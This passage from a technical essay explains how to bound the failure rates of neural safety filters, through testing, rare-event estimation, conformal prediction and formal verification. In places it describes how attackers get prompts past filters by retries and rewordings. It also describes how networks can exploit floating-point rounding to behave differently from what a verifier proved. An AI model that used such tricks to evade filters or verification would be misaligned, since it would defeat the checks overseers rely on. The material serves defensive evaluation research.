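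The same gap affects training. If the highest loss that any permitted perturbation could cause on an example were low enough, none could fool the network there. But gradient ascent only finds a perturbation with a high loss, and another could have a higher one. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search 100,000 times on individual images and always ended up with similar losses. They took this as evidence that gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima could exist.

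Stronger searches often find more failures. Mądry and colleagues' own CIFAR10 network had a robust accuracy of 50.0% against a 7-step search and 45.8% against a 20-step one. A later modification of the top RobustBench model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been a record, but further attacks reduced this to 73.10%. Much larger drops are common for defences that make the gradient uninformative, for example by adding randomness or abrupt jumps. A search that relies on the gradient then fails even though misclassified images are still nearby. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, warns that a naive evaluation of such a defence gives a false sense of security. Many published defences have failed once researchers tailored an evaluation to them. For example, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere"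 Defense*, reduced that defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR10 from 62% to 11%.

A robust accuracy score can still support a distributional guarantee about the attacks used to measure it. The calculation is the same as for ordinary accuracy. If the top model scores 73.71% on 10,000 fresh test images, then with 95% confidence it would withstand AutoAttack on at least 72.5% of images from the same distribution. The 1.2-point margin does not account for failures that only a stronger attack would find.

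## How low a failure rate can testing establish?

To bound the miss rate of a finished filter, a team can run it on fresh harmful prompts and count the ones it lets through. Let *p* be the probability that the filter lets through a harmful prompt drawn at random from the input distribution. Each test prompt is then an independent trial that fails with probability *p*, so the number of misses among *n* prompts follows the binomial distribution:

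Pr [ exactly *j* misses ] = C(*n*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*),

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* prompts out of *n*.

Suppose the test produces *k* misses. The higher the true miss rate *p* is, the less likely a test is to produce *k* or fewer. The *Clopper–Pearson bound* is the value of *p* at which that probability is exactly 5%. The true miss rate can exceed the bound only if the test's count is among the lowest 5% of those that rate would give, which happens in at most one test in twenty. The team can therefore state with 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than the bound.

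With no misses, the condition is (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* is about 3/*n*. The bounds for a filter tested on 10,000 harmful prompts are as follows.

| Misses in 10,000 | Observed miss rate | Upper bound with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.030% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.047% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.105% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.170% |

If a classifier makes no errors in the test, Hoeffding's inequality would give an upper bound of 1.2% on its failure rate, about 40 times the exact binomial bound. The bound is looser because the inequality allows for the larger random variation that occurs when the error rate is near one half.

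Like any estimate from fresh test inputs, the bound holds for any network, and it is usually much tighter than bounds from training data. But the prompts must be drawn independently from the input distribution, the filter must be fixed before the test, and the labels must be correct. If the labelers overlook the same disguised requests as the filter, those prompts never enter the test set, and the test doesn't count the filter's misses on them.

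To show that a filter misses fewer than one in a million harmful prompts, a team needs to test it on about three million harmful prompts without a single miss. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, the team has to search about three billion prompts to find that many. The filter's true miss rate also has to be far below one in a million for it to be likely to pass. A filter that misses one in two million has only a 22% chance of passing, and a 95% chance requires a miss rate of about one in 58 million.

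### Using the test set twice

The bound fails if developers use the test results to improve the filter. Suppose a team tries 1,000 versions, each with a true miss rate of 0.05%, on the same 10,000 prompts. Each version misses five prompts on average, but has a 0.7% chance of missing none. If the versions err independently, about seven of them will miss none. The team picks one of these and reports a bound of 0.03%, which is below the true rate.

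The correction is the same as for a finite class of classifiers. Dividing the 5% among 1,000 versions raises the bound for a perfect score to 0.099%, and this bound holds for whichever version the team picks. This works only if the team fixed the list of versions before the first test. If the team builds each version in response to the previous one's results, the correction has to cover every version it might have built, and that number grows quickly.

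If a team trains its filter to block the five test prompts it missed, the filter will probably miss none when the team repeats the test, but that result is little evidence of how it handles other prompts. The patched filter is a new classifier, so the team needs new prompts to get a valid bound on its failure rate.

### The rates asked of life-critical software

Engineers met this problem long before they used neural networks in safety-critical systems. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers systems such as flight controls, which must typically have a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ on a mission of one to ten hours. If the probability is 10⁻⁹ over ten hours, one copy of the system would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running side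 by side, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. By the binomial calculation, bounding the failure probability at that level with 95% confidence would take three times as long, even if no copy failed.

Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement would still take too much testing to be practical. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. A flight controller that reads ten inputs a second needs a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

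Butler and Finelli accept that testing can establish very low failure rates for a system that handles few inputs and runs much faster in tests than in use. A safety filter is closer to such a system than a flight controller is. At a tenth of a second per prompt, one machine can run three million prompts in three and a half days. But Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also determine whether each answer is correct. At one minute per prompt, labelling them all would take one person about 25 working years.

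Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a Bayesian argument, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing will survive a further time *t* with probability

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

Setting *t* equal to *t*₀ gives one half, so after 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%. A 50% chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion hours of failure-free operation first. Requiring a rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour is not absurd, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

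A strong prior belief in a product's reliability would reduce the testing needed, but a record of success with the same development method isn't enough evidence to justify one. By a similar calculation, if all *n* previous products succeeded, the probability that the next one also succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of failing.

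Mechanical engineers can also gain confidence in a part by testing it under far more stress than it will meet in use. If it survives, they can expect it to withstand ordinary stress too. This inference relies on continuity, which Littlewood and Strigini argue software usually lacks, because programs fail on particular combinations of events rather than under excessive stress. Neural networks have the same problem. An image classifier that tolerates heavy random noise may still fail after a deliberately chosen change a hundredth the size. As *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes, the safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

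### Evidence of generalisation in aviation

European aviation regulators must decide what evidence to accept for learned systems. In 2021, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) said "the main challenge" was guaranteeing adequate performance on unseen operational data, according to Aviation Today (2021). It proposed a process called *learning assurance*, which extends the checks on ordinary software to the data and the training. An EASA paper (2026) for regulators in Asia and the Pacific describes a research project on practical methods and tools for model generalisation, model robustness, and the completeness and representativeness of data.

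EASA's March 2024 guidance sets out which parts of learning assurance a developer has to repeat when reusing a model. If a model approved for one airport moves to another, the developer has to meet the objectives on collecting and labelling data again, along with most of those on the learning process, even though the model has the same job. If only the computing hardware changes, the developer can reuse the earlier evidence about learning and has to verify only the new implementation. This fits the binomial bound, which depends on the input distribution, because a different airport changes that distribution.

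In its 2026 paper for regulators, EASA asks for evidence that a system works "within its declared operational domain". Regulators should ask how developers have verified a model's performance, generalisation and robustness, and whether the tests cover abnormal conditions and edge cases. The amount of evidence needed depends on the risk and on how far people rely on the output. A tool may need no qualification of its own if something else fully and independently checks everything it produces. The model then doesn't have to meet the failure rate required of the whole system, so testing doesn't have to show that it does. EASA published a further version of the guidance for comment in June 2026, and rulemaking continues.

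### Estimating failures too rare to count

A test without misses gives the same bound on the failure rate whether the filter blocked every prompt easily or nearly let some through. Methods for estimating rare failures take into account how close each prompt came to getting through, but they require an extra assumption.

Language models are well suited to this because they choose their words partly at random. A model may refuse the same harmful query 9,999 times and give a harmful answer once, so each query has its own probability of producing harm. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured these probabilities on a small set of queries and extrapolated to the worst query in a much larger set. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability of harm that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for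 large *n*, −ln *Q*(*n*) often falls as a power of *n*, so each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −ln *Q*(*n*) by the same factor.

Suppose one query in 100 has a probability of harm of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, it will be 2.67 for one query in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 0.2% and 1.7%. So even if a model looked safe on 1,000 queries, a set of 100,000 could be expected to include one that causes harm about once in 60 attempts.

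Jones and colleagues fitted this curve to the ten riskiest queries in samples of 100 to 1,000 and forecast how risky the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 would be. They asked Claude models about dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time, but some were so far off that the average error was a factor of about 50. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and checked them for a key word, the average error was a factor of 1.5.

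The forecast assumes that the ten riskiest queries already lie in the part of the distribution where the power law applies. It would fail if some rare trick worked every time but left no trace in the sample. Unlike the binomial bound, the forecast also has no confidence level. The same idea could apply to a filter, with its score replacing the probability of harm, but the scores of harmful prompts would have to follow a similarly regular pattern.

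Measuring each query's probability of harm can itself take thousands of samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce this number by *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight every harmful answer *y* by

probability of *y* under the original model / probability of *y* under the altered model.

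The average weight, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates the original model's probability of harm. For example, suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁴ and the altered version gives it with probability 0.5. Each occurrence has a weight of 0.0002. About 250 of 500 samples from the altered version will contain it, so the average is about 10⁻⁴. With 500 samples from the original model, the team would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

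On 313 harmful queries, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using a tenth to a twentieth as many. The comparison is uncertain for rare answers, since ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.1% with an exact 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. The experiment also showed that testing a single answer per query can miss many failures. The model Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the queries when it answered each once with its most likely words, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 random samples per query.

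Importance sampling doesn't need a power law, and the average of the weights is correct in expectation if the altered model can produce every harmful answer the original can. A finite sample may still miss a kind of harm that the alteration doesn't make more common. The method also needs access to the model's parameters and a second model to judge which answers are harmful, and any systematic mistakes by the judge will bias the estimate.

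*Adaptive splitting* breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used it to estimate how often a small language model ranks a particular token as the most likely next one, for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The procedure starts with random internal activations and scores each by how close it comes to producing the token. It discards those that score below a threshold, copies the rest, and changes the copies slightly at random without letting their scores fall below the threshold. Then it raises the threshold and repeats. If each of nine rounds keeps a tenth of the activations, the estimate is 0.1⁹ = 10⁻⁹.

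In its ideal form, adaptive splitting gives the right answer on average. But Parulekar and Liu have to draw activations from a fitted approximation to the true distribution, and a poor fit in the tail biases the result. They compared their method with an older one that divides each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, adaptive splitting did better on the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Methods that searched for suitable input text often found none and returned an estimate of zero, which is the most dangerous error for a safety test.

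### Conformal prediction

A team may prefer a guarantee attached to each answer. *Conformal prediction*, which Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, makes a classifier output a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. In a common version, the team takes 999 fresh labelled prompts and scores how poorly each true label fits the classifier's output. The score could be 1 − *f*(*x*) for a harmful prompt and *f*(*x*) for a harmless one. The 950th smallest score becomes the cutoff. For a new prompt, the set includes every label whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

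If the new prompt comes from the same distribution as the other 999, the strangeness of its true label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. So it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950, in which case the set contains the true label. Ties can only raise this probability. The argument works for any classifier, but a bad one produces many sets that contain both labels. A system can treat those prompts as "undecided" and pass them to a person.

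The same ranking argument can set a filter's threshold. With 9,999 harmful prompts, the team can place the threshold at the lowest score any of them received. A new harmful prompt then scores below the threshold with probability at most one in 10,000. This argument can't guarantee a lower rate from the same prompts unless the filter blocks everything, so conformal prediction requires as much data as ordinary testing. The lowest score may also be so low that the filter blocks most harmless prompts.

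The miss rate of one in 10,000 is an average over possible calibration samples as well as new prompts. An unlucky sample can make the rate higher, but the chance of drawing one that pushes it above 0.03% is at most 5%. The same formula gives the 0.03% figure for a test of 10,000 prompts without misses.

Averaging over prompts can hide a complete failure on some of them. If 5% of prompts are in Welsh, the sets could be wrong for every Welsh prompt and right for all the rest, and coverage would still be 95%. The team can fix this by calibrating separately on Welsh prompts, provided it thinks of the group in advance and has enough examples. It can't extend the fix to every individual prompt. In the early 2010s, Vovk and, separately, Lei and Wasserman proved that any method that guarantees coverage at each input, whatever the distribution, must give nearly useless sets.

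If a prompt makes up one in a billion draws from a filter's input distribution, a calibration sample of 10,000 contains it with probability at most one in 100,000. Suppose the prompt is harmful in one world and harmless in another, and the two worlds are otherwise identical. A sample without the prompt looks the same in both worlds, so the method can't use it to distinguish them. The method must therefore include "harmful" in its set with probability 95% in case the prompt is harmful, and "harmless" with probability 95% in case it is harmless. Both labels must then be in the set at least about 90% of the time, however obvious the prompt looks.

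As with no-free-lunch, getting around the theorem requires an assumption that connects the label of an unseen prompt to the labels of others. The theorem doesn't rule out local guarantees, because these concern whether the classifier's own answer changes, which one can determine from the network without knowing the true label.

### When someone chooses the inputs

The binomial bound, the forecasts across queries and conformal prediction all treat future prompts as random draws from the distribution that supplied the test prompts. Suppose a filter has a miss rate of one in 10,000. An attacker who merely draws harmful prompts at random, independently of each other, gets at least one of 10,000 past the filter with probability

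1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 = 63%.

If a filter misses one in 10,000 of the prompts it should block, an attacker who tries 30,000 has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. A program can send that many quickly unless the system limits or suspends its account. Once a prompt has worked, the attacker can reuse and share it, so the filter's miss rate in use can rise far above one in 10,000.

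A guided search needs far fewer attempts, as it did on the concentric spheres. That search followed the network's gradient, but attackers can make progress on language models without using gradients. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful query 25 times, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one query, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most effective rewording. Getting a harmful answer would take about a million attempts on average by repeating the original, but no more than about 130 by cycling through all 25 rewordings without knowing which was best.

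These figures are for a model's own refusals rather than a separate filter, but the statistical problem is the same. A low failure rate for one wording is weak evidence of a low rate for another, and an attacker can switch between wordings. Jones and colleagues limit their forecasts to attackers who don't adapt their queries to the model.

A team can include attacks in its test by drawing prompts from an attack program. The binomial bound then applies only to prompts from that program, just as a robust accuracy score measured with AutoAttack applies only to AutoAttack's attacks. The bound stops applying once attackers study the filter and change their method, because their new prompts come from a distribution that depends on the filter's weaknesses. Testing more of the old attacks won't restore the guarantee unless the team can limit how far the new distribution differs from the one it tested.

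## Can a proof cover every input in a region?

Unlike a test result, a proof about every input in a region still holds when an attacker picks the input from that region. *Formal verification* is the search for such proofs. Given a network *F*, a set of inputs *X* and a property *P*, the problem is to determine whether

*P*(*F*, *z*) holds for every *z* in *X*.

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that in classification, the property is often that every input in *X* gets the same label as some fixed input. The proof is a local guarantee if *X* is everything within ε of that input, and a regional guarantee if *X* is a region described in advance.

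### Why the problem is hard

Most work on verification concerns networks built from *ReLU* units. Each unit computes a weighted sum *z* of its inputs and outputs ReLU(*z*), the larger of *z* and zero. It is "on" when *z* is positive and "off" otherwise. If every input in a box turned on the same units, the network would be linear over that box, and its lowest output would be easy to find. But different inputs can produce different on-off patterns, and 300 units have 2^300 possible patterns, or about 2 × 10^90.

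*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists for a ReLU network is *NP-complete*. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but an algorithm that could always decide quickly whether one exists would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

Satisfiability is the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, and a ReLU network can encode it. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the clause "*a* or *b* or not *c*" can be represented by the unit ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*), which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. With one such unit for each clause, a network output equal to 1 minus the sum of the units reaches 1 only when every clause is true.

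The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, which are neither true nor false. To exclude them, the network computes ReLU(*x*) − 2 ReLU(*x* − 0.5) for every variable *x*. This term is zero when *x* is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A second output adds up these terms, so it is zero only when every variable is 0 or 1. Some input makes the first output 1 and the second 0 if and only if some assignment satisfies the formula.

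NP-completeness describes how hard a problem is in the worst case. The 2026 verification competition, VNN-COMP, included 100 networks that encode random formulas with up to 100 variables, and four verifiers solved all of them.

### Bounds worked by hand

Verifiers usually avoid going through the on-off patterns by calculating a range that is certain to contain the output. Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 and *x*₂ between −0.1 and 0.1, and the output

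*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) + 0.3.

At the centre of this box, where *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 0, the output *y* is 0.3. If a positive output means "harmful", a proof that *y* is positive throughout the box would be a local guarantee with ε = 0.1.

*Interval bound propagation* passes ranges through the network one layer at a time. Both *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₁ + *x*₂ lie between 0.8 and 1.2, and since these values are positive, ReLU leaves them unchanged. The difference between two numbers in that range is between −0.4 and 0.4. Adding 0.3 gives *y* a range of [−0.1, 0.7], which includes negative numbers, so the proof fails.

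The range is too wide because the method treats the two units as independent. For *y* to be −0.1, *x*₁ − *x*₂ would have to be 0.8 while *x*₁ + *x*₂ was 1.2. That requires *x*₂ = 0.2, which is outside the box.

*Linear bound propagation* keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. Both units are on throughout the box, so

*y* = (*x*₁ − *x*₂) − (*x*₁ + *x*₂) + 0.3 = 0.3 − 2*x*₂.

The two *x*₁ terms cancel, and *y* lies between 0.1 and 0.5. This proves that the output is positive for all of the infinitely many inputs in the box.

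### Units that can be on or off

The calculation was exact because neither unit could switch off. If a unit's input *z* can be anywhere from −1 to 1, no single linear formula gives its output. The *triangle relaxation* replaces the bent curve of ReLU(*z*) with the smallest triangle that contains it, which three inequalities describe:

ReLU(*z*) ≥ 0, ReLU(*z*) ≥ *z*, and ReLU(*z*) ≤ (*z* + 1)/2.

At *z* = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 0.5. A verifier that uses the triangle is sound, but it may fail to prove some true statements. Consider the output

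*y* = 0.6 − ReLU(*z*) + 2 ReLU(*z* − 0.5).

Its true minimum is 0.1, at *z* = 0.5. The triangle allows ReLU(*z*) to be as high as 0.75 there, which gives a lower bound of −0.15.

Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If *z* is at most 0, both ReLUs output 0 and *y* is 0.6. If *z* is at least 0, ReLU(*z*) equals *z*, so *y* is 0.6 − *z* + 2 ReLU(*z* − 0.5). The remaining ReLU is at least 0 and at least *z* − 0.5, and adding these two bounds shows that twice its value is at least *z* − 0.5. Therefore *y* is at least 0.6 − *z* + (*z* − 0.5) = 0.1. The output is positive in both cases, which completes the proof.

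*Branch and bound* repeats this step. For each case, the verifier calculates a bound and stops working on that case if the bound proves the property. It also searches for a counterexample, and if it finds one, the property is false. Otherwise it splits the case again, either on another unit or by dividing the range of an input. When every unit in a case is fixed as on or off, the network is linear there, so in exact arithmetic the procedure eventually reaches an answer. But each split can double the number of cases, and a verifier may run out of time before it finishes.

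Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, postpones splitting by letting a unit's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input and repairing the inconsistency as it runs. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which describes a verification framework for convolutional networks, notes that in many cases the solver does not have to split at all.

The leading verifier today, α,β-CROWN, relies on fast linear bounds. It replaces the triangle's two lower edges with a single line, ReLU(*z*) ≥ *a*·*z*, which is valid for any slope *a* from 0 to 1. The slope affects the final bound. When *z* is between 0 and 1, applying such a line to ReLU(*z* − 0.5) gives a lower bound on *y* of −0.4 with slope 0 or 1, but 0.1 with slope one half. The α in the name refers to a method that adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to make the final bound as high as possible, and the β to one that includes the conditions from earlier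 splits in the same calculation. Graphics processors can run both on many cases at once.

### The 2026 competition

α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP 2026. It had also won the year before, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 tasks on 467 networks. The table lists the verifiers in order of their final score.

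| Verifier | Properties proved | Properties refuted | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 799 | 759 | 10 |
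| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The winner solved 94% of the tasks, but the contestants propose many of the tasks and vote on which ones count, so this figure doesn't measure the success rate of verification in general. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that runs a gradient attack and then calculates linear bounds without splitting, solved 46%, mostly by refuting properties. It proved only 544 properties, compared with the winner's 1,982, so splitting and other refinements matter most for proofs.

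Vibecheck finished less than 3% behind the winner and had no incorrect results. Ladner and colleagues report that its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

The last column counts both false proofs and refutations that came without a valid counterexample, so it doesn't show how many proofs were false. Agate's developer blames its poor result partly on a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. Of NeuralSAT's 94 errors, 86 occurred on safeNLP, a set of tasks about small sentence classifiers. The winner's only error occurred on a benchmark containing counterexamples designed to be hard for gradient attacks to find.

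False proofs can also go unnoticed. On 200 tasks about small vision transformers, the verifier ACT reported a proof for all 200, and α,β-CROWN for 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT received full points. ACT may have the better method for these networks. But the benchmark's designers had already removed most images for which an attack succeeded, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT was also penalized on two other benchmarks.

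The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, but the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the largest network, an older ImageNet classifier called VGG16, though some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change. It failed on 77 tasks involving vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters, where every colour value could change by up to 1/255. Difficulty depends on how many units can switch on or off within the region and how loose the bounds become as they pass through the layers.

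### Training networks for verification

Ordinary training does not aim to make a network's bounds tight. *Certified training* changes the network so that a verifier can prove more about it. It calculates an upper bound on the loss that any permitted perturbation could cause, for example by interval bound propagation, and adjusts the weights to lower that bound. Adversarial training instead searches for a perturbation that causes a high loss.

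The drawback is that training then also penalises networks for loose bounds. The two-input network above never outputs less than 0.1 in its box, but its interval bound is −0.1, so interval training would change its weights even though it was already correct. Newer methods reduce this effect by minimising a weighted average of the interval loss and the loss that an attack finds. One such method, MTL-IBP, produced the six image classifiers in the table, which come from a VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark. For each network, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images.

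| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

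At 8/255, the standard network has a proof of correctness for about a third of CIFAR10's test images, and it misclassifies more than four in ten of the unaltered images. The best adversarially trained network gets 93.68% of unaltered images right, so a developer who requires proofs currently has to accept a much less accurate classifier.

Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 timed out, using about 35 days of computing without giving an answer. This makes it hard to tell which network is more robust. At 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the standard one's. But if the property held in every unfinished task, the wide network's robust accuracy would be 74.6% and the standard one's 72.6%. The ranking may therefore reflect the limits of the verifier rather than the networks. Ladner and colleagues describe verification time as a major bottleneck, since better training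 is of limited use if nobody can prove the resulting guarantees.

### Regions with a physical meaning

A local guarantee covers only the neighbourhood of one image because nobody can write down the set of all cat pictures as a condition on pixel values. For some networks, each input value has a meaning of its own, so an engineer can describe a whole class of situations as a condition on those values.

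The standard example is ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each of its 45 networks has 300 ReLU units and takes five inputs: the distance to an intruding aircraft, its direction, its relative heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. Each network outputs scores for five possible advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn to the left, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One property covers situations in which the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, and requires that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score. This is a regional guarantee because it applies to every combination of distances, angles and speeds in the stated ranges, including those that no test flight has produced.

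Reluplex could handle the ACAS Xu networks in 2017, when earlier methods had managed only networks a tenth as large. Its verification times ran from seconds to days, and some tasks never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 ACAS Xu tasks within a limit of 116 seconds per task. They proved 139 properties and refuted 47, so some of the networks don't meet the requirements engineers wrote for them.

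The ten proved properties cover only cases in which the engineers could say in advance what the network must or must not do, so they don't establish that its advice is right in every situation. The proofs also assume the five inputs are correct, so they don't rule out bad advice when a sensor reports the wrong distance.

For some other control systems, a property can cover the entire range of states. In VNN-COMP's *cersyve* benchmark, each network combines a model of a machine with its controller and a function that is supposed to certify safety. The verifier has to prove that the function does so in every state within the stated limits. The systems have two to six state variables. The leading verifiers proved the property in six of the 12 tasks and refuted it in the other six.

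For images, researchers can sometimes obtain meaningful inputs by placing a second network, a *generative model*, in front of the classifier to turn a few numbers into a picture. In one benchmark, the generative model slants a handwritten digit by varying amounts, and the verifier checks whether the classifier still recognises every slanted version. Several verifiers solved all 72 tasks, proving 64 properties and refuting eight. Each proof covers far larger changes than a few brightness steps per pixel, but only for pictures that the generative model can produce, and a real slanted digit may differ from all of them.

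### Proofs over the whole input space

When the set of possible inputs is finite, a proof can cover all of them. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million inputs, so a computer can try them all. The result is an average over inputs, like a test score, but without sampling error.

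Checking every input becomes infeasible as inputs get longer, because each additional number multiplies the work by 64. Gross and colleagues therefore also constructed shorter proofs that rely on understanding how the network finds the largest number. Shorter proofs tended to give weaker bounds, but a more faithful account of the network's mechanism tightened them. The main obstacle was that small errors with no recognisable pattern add up, and a short proof has to use the worst case for each one.

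In *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote the weights of neural networks directly from plain-language task descriptions, without any training. Of 15 such networks, 12 were proved to be exact on every input in a stated domain, one of them after a single constant was corrected. One network checks whether a 16-digit card number has a valid check digit. There are 10^16 such numbers, but the network's output depends only on a total with 145 possible values, so the proof needed to check just those totals, which took a tenth of a second.

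The proofs also establish where a network stops being correct. For example, a network that computes the shortest route through a graph is exact for distances up to 4,096 and outputs 4,096 for anything longer. In a further trial with 30 new descriptions, 25 of the language model's first attempts were provably exact.

Unlike judging harm, all these tasks have an exact definition of the right answer, so a proof can cover every input. For the same reason, they hardly need a neural network. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program is simpler for a standalone rule.

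### From the proof to the running program

Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but deployed networks round their numbers, to about seven significant digits in the common 32-bit format. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this rounding to find inputs that refute the answers of two verifiers. They searched for images almost exactly ε from the decision boundary, where a tiny rounding error can change the answer.

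In 2025, Szász and colleagues exploited rounding to build networks that detect a machine's precision, or the order in which it adds numbers, and behave differently depending on the result. These networks misled every verifier the team tested. Slides by the car-parts company Continental (2026) illustrate the trick with the sum of 1, 1 and 2^53 in 64-bit arithmetic, which stores numbers just above 2^53 in steps of 2. If the machine starts by adding 1 to 2^53, the result rounds back to 2^53, and adding the other 1 has no effect either. If it adds the two 1s first, it gets 2^53 + 2.

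Subtracting 2^53 then leaves either 0 or 2, and a network can use this as a switch. Suppose a verifier adds the small numbers first, calculates that the switch is always at 2, and proves that the filter behaves well. On a machine that adds them in the other order, the switch is at 0, and the filter could let through prompts that the proof appeared to cover. The order often depends on the processor and the software, which the specification usually omits.

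How much this matters depends on who supplied the weights. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that compares a network's margin with its Lipschitz constant times ε. Other researchers had formally verified the certifier, which calculates with exact fractions. For ordinarily obtained weights, Murray found false certificates only at Euclidean distances of about two millionths or less, and none at the distances people care about, such as 0.3 for MNIST.

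Murray then altered the MNIST network by adding a million to every unit of its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect again at the output. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers close to a million are spaced 1/16 apart, so rounding removes much of the detail before the subtraction. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those images, Murray found another image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. The same alteration produced 204 false certificates for a network that recognises clothing and 370 for a CIFAR10 network. A buyer who checks weights from an untrusted supplier can therefore receive a false certificate even from a verified certifier.

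Murray's solution is to demand a larger margin. The new certifier accepts an input only if

margin > *L*ε + *E*,

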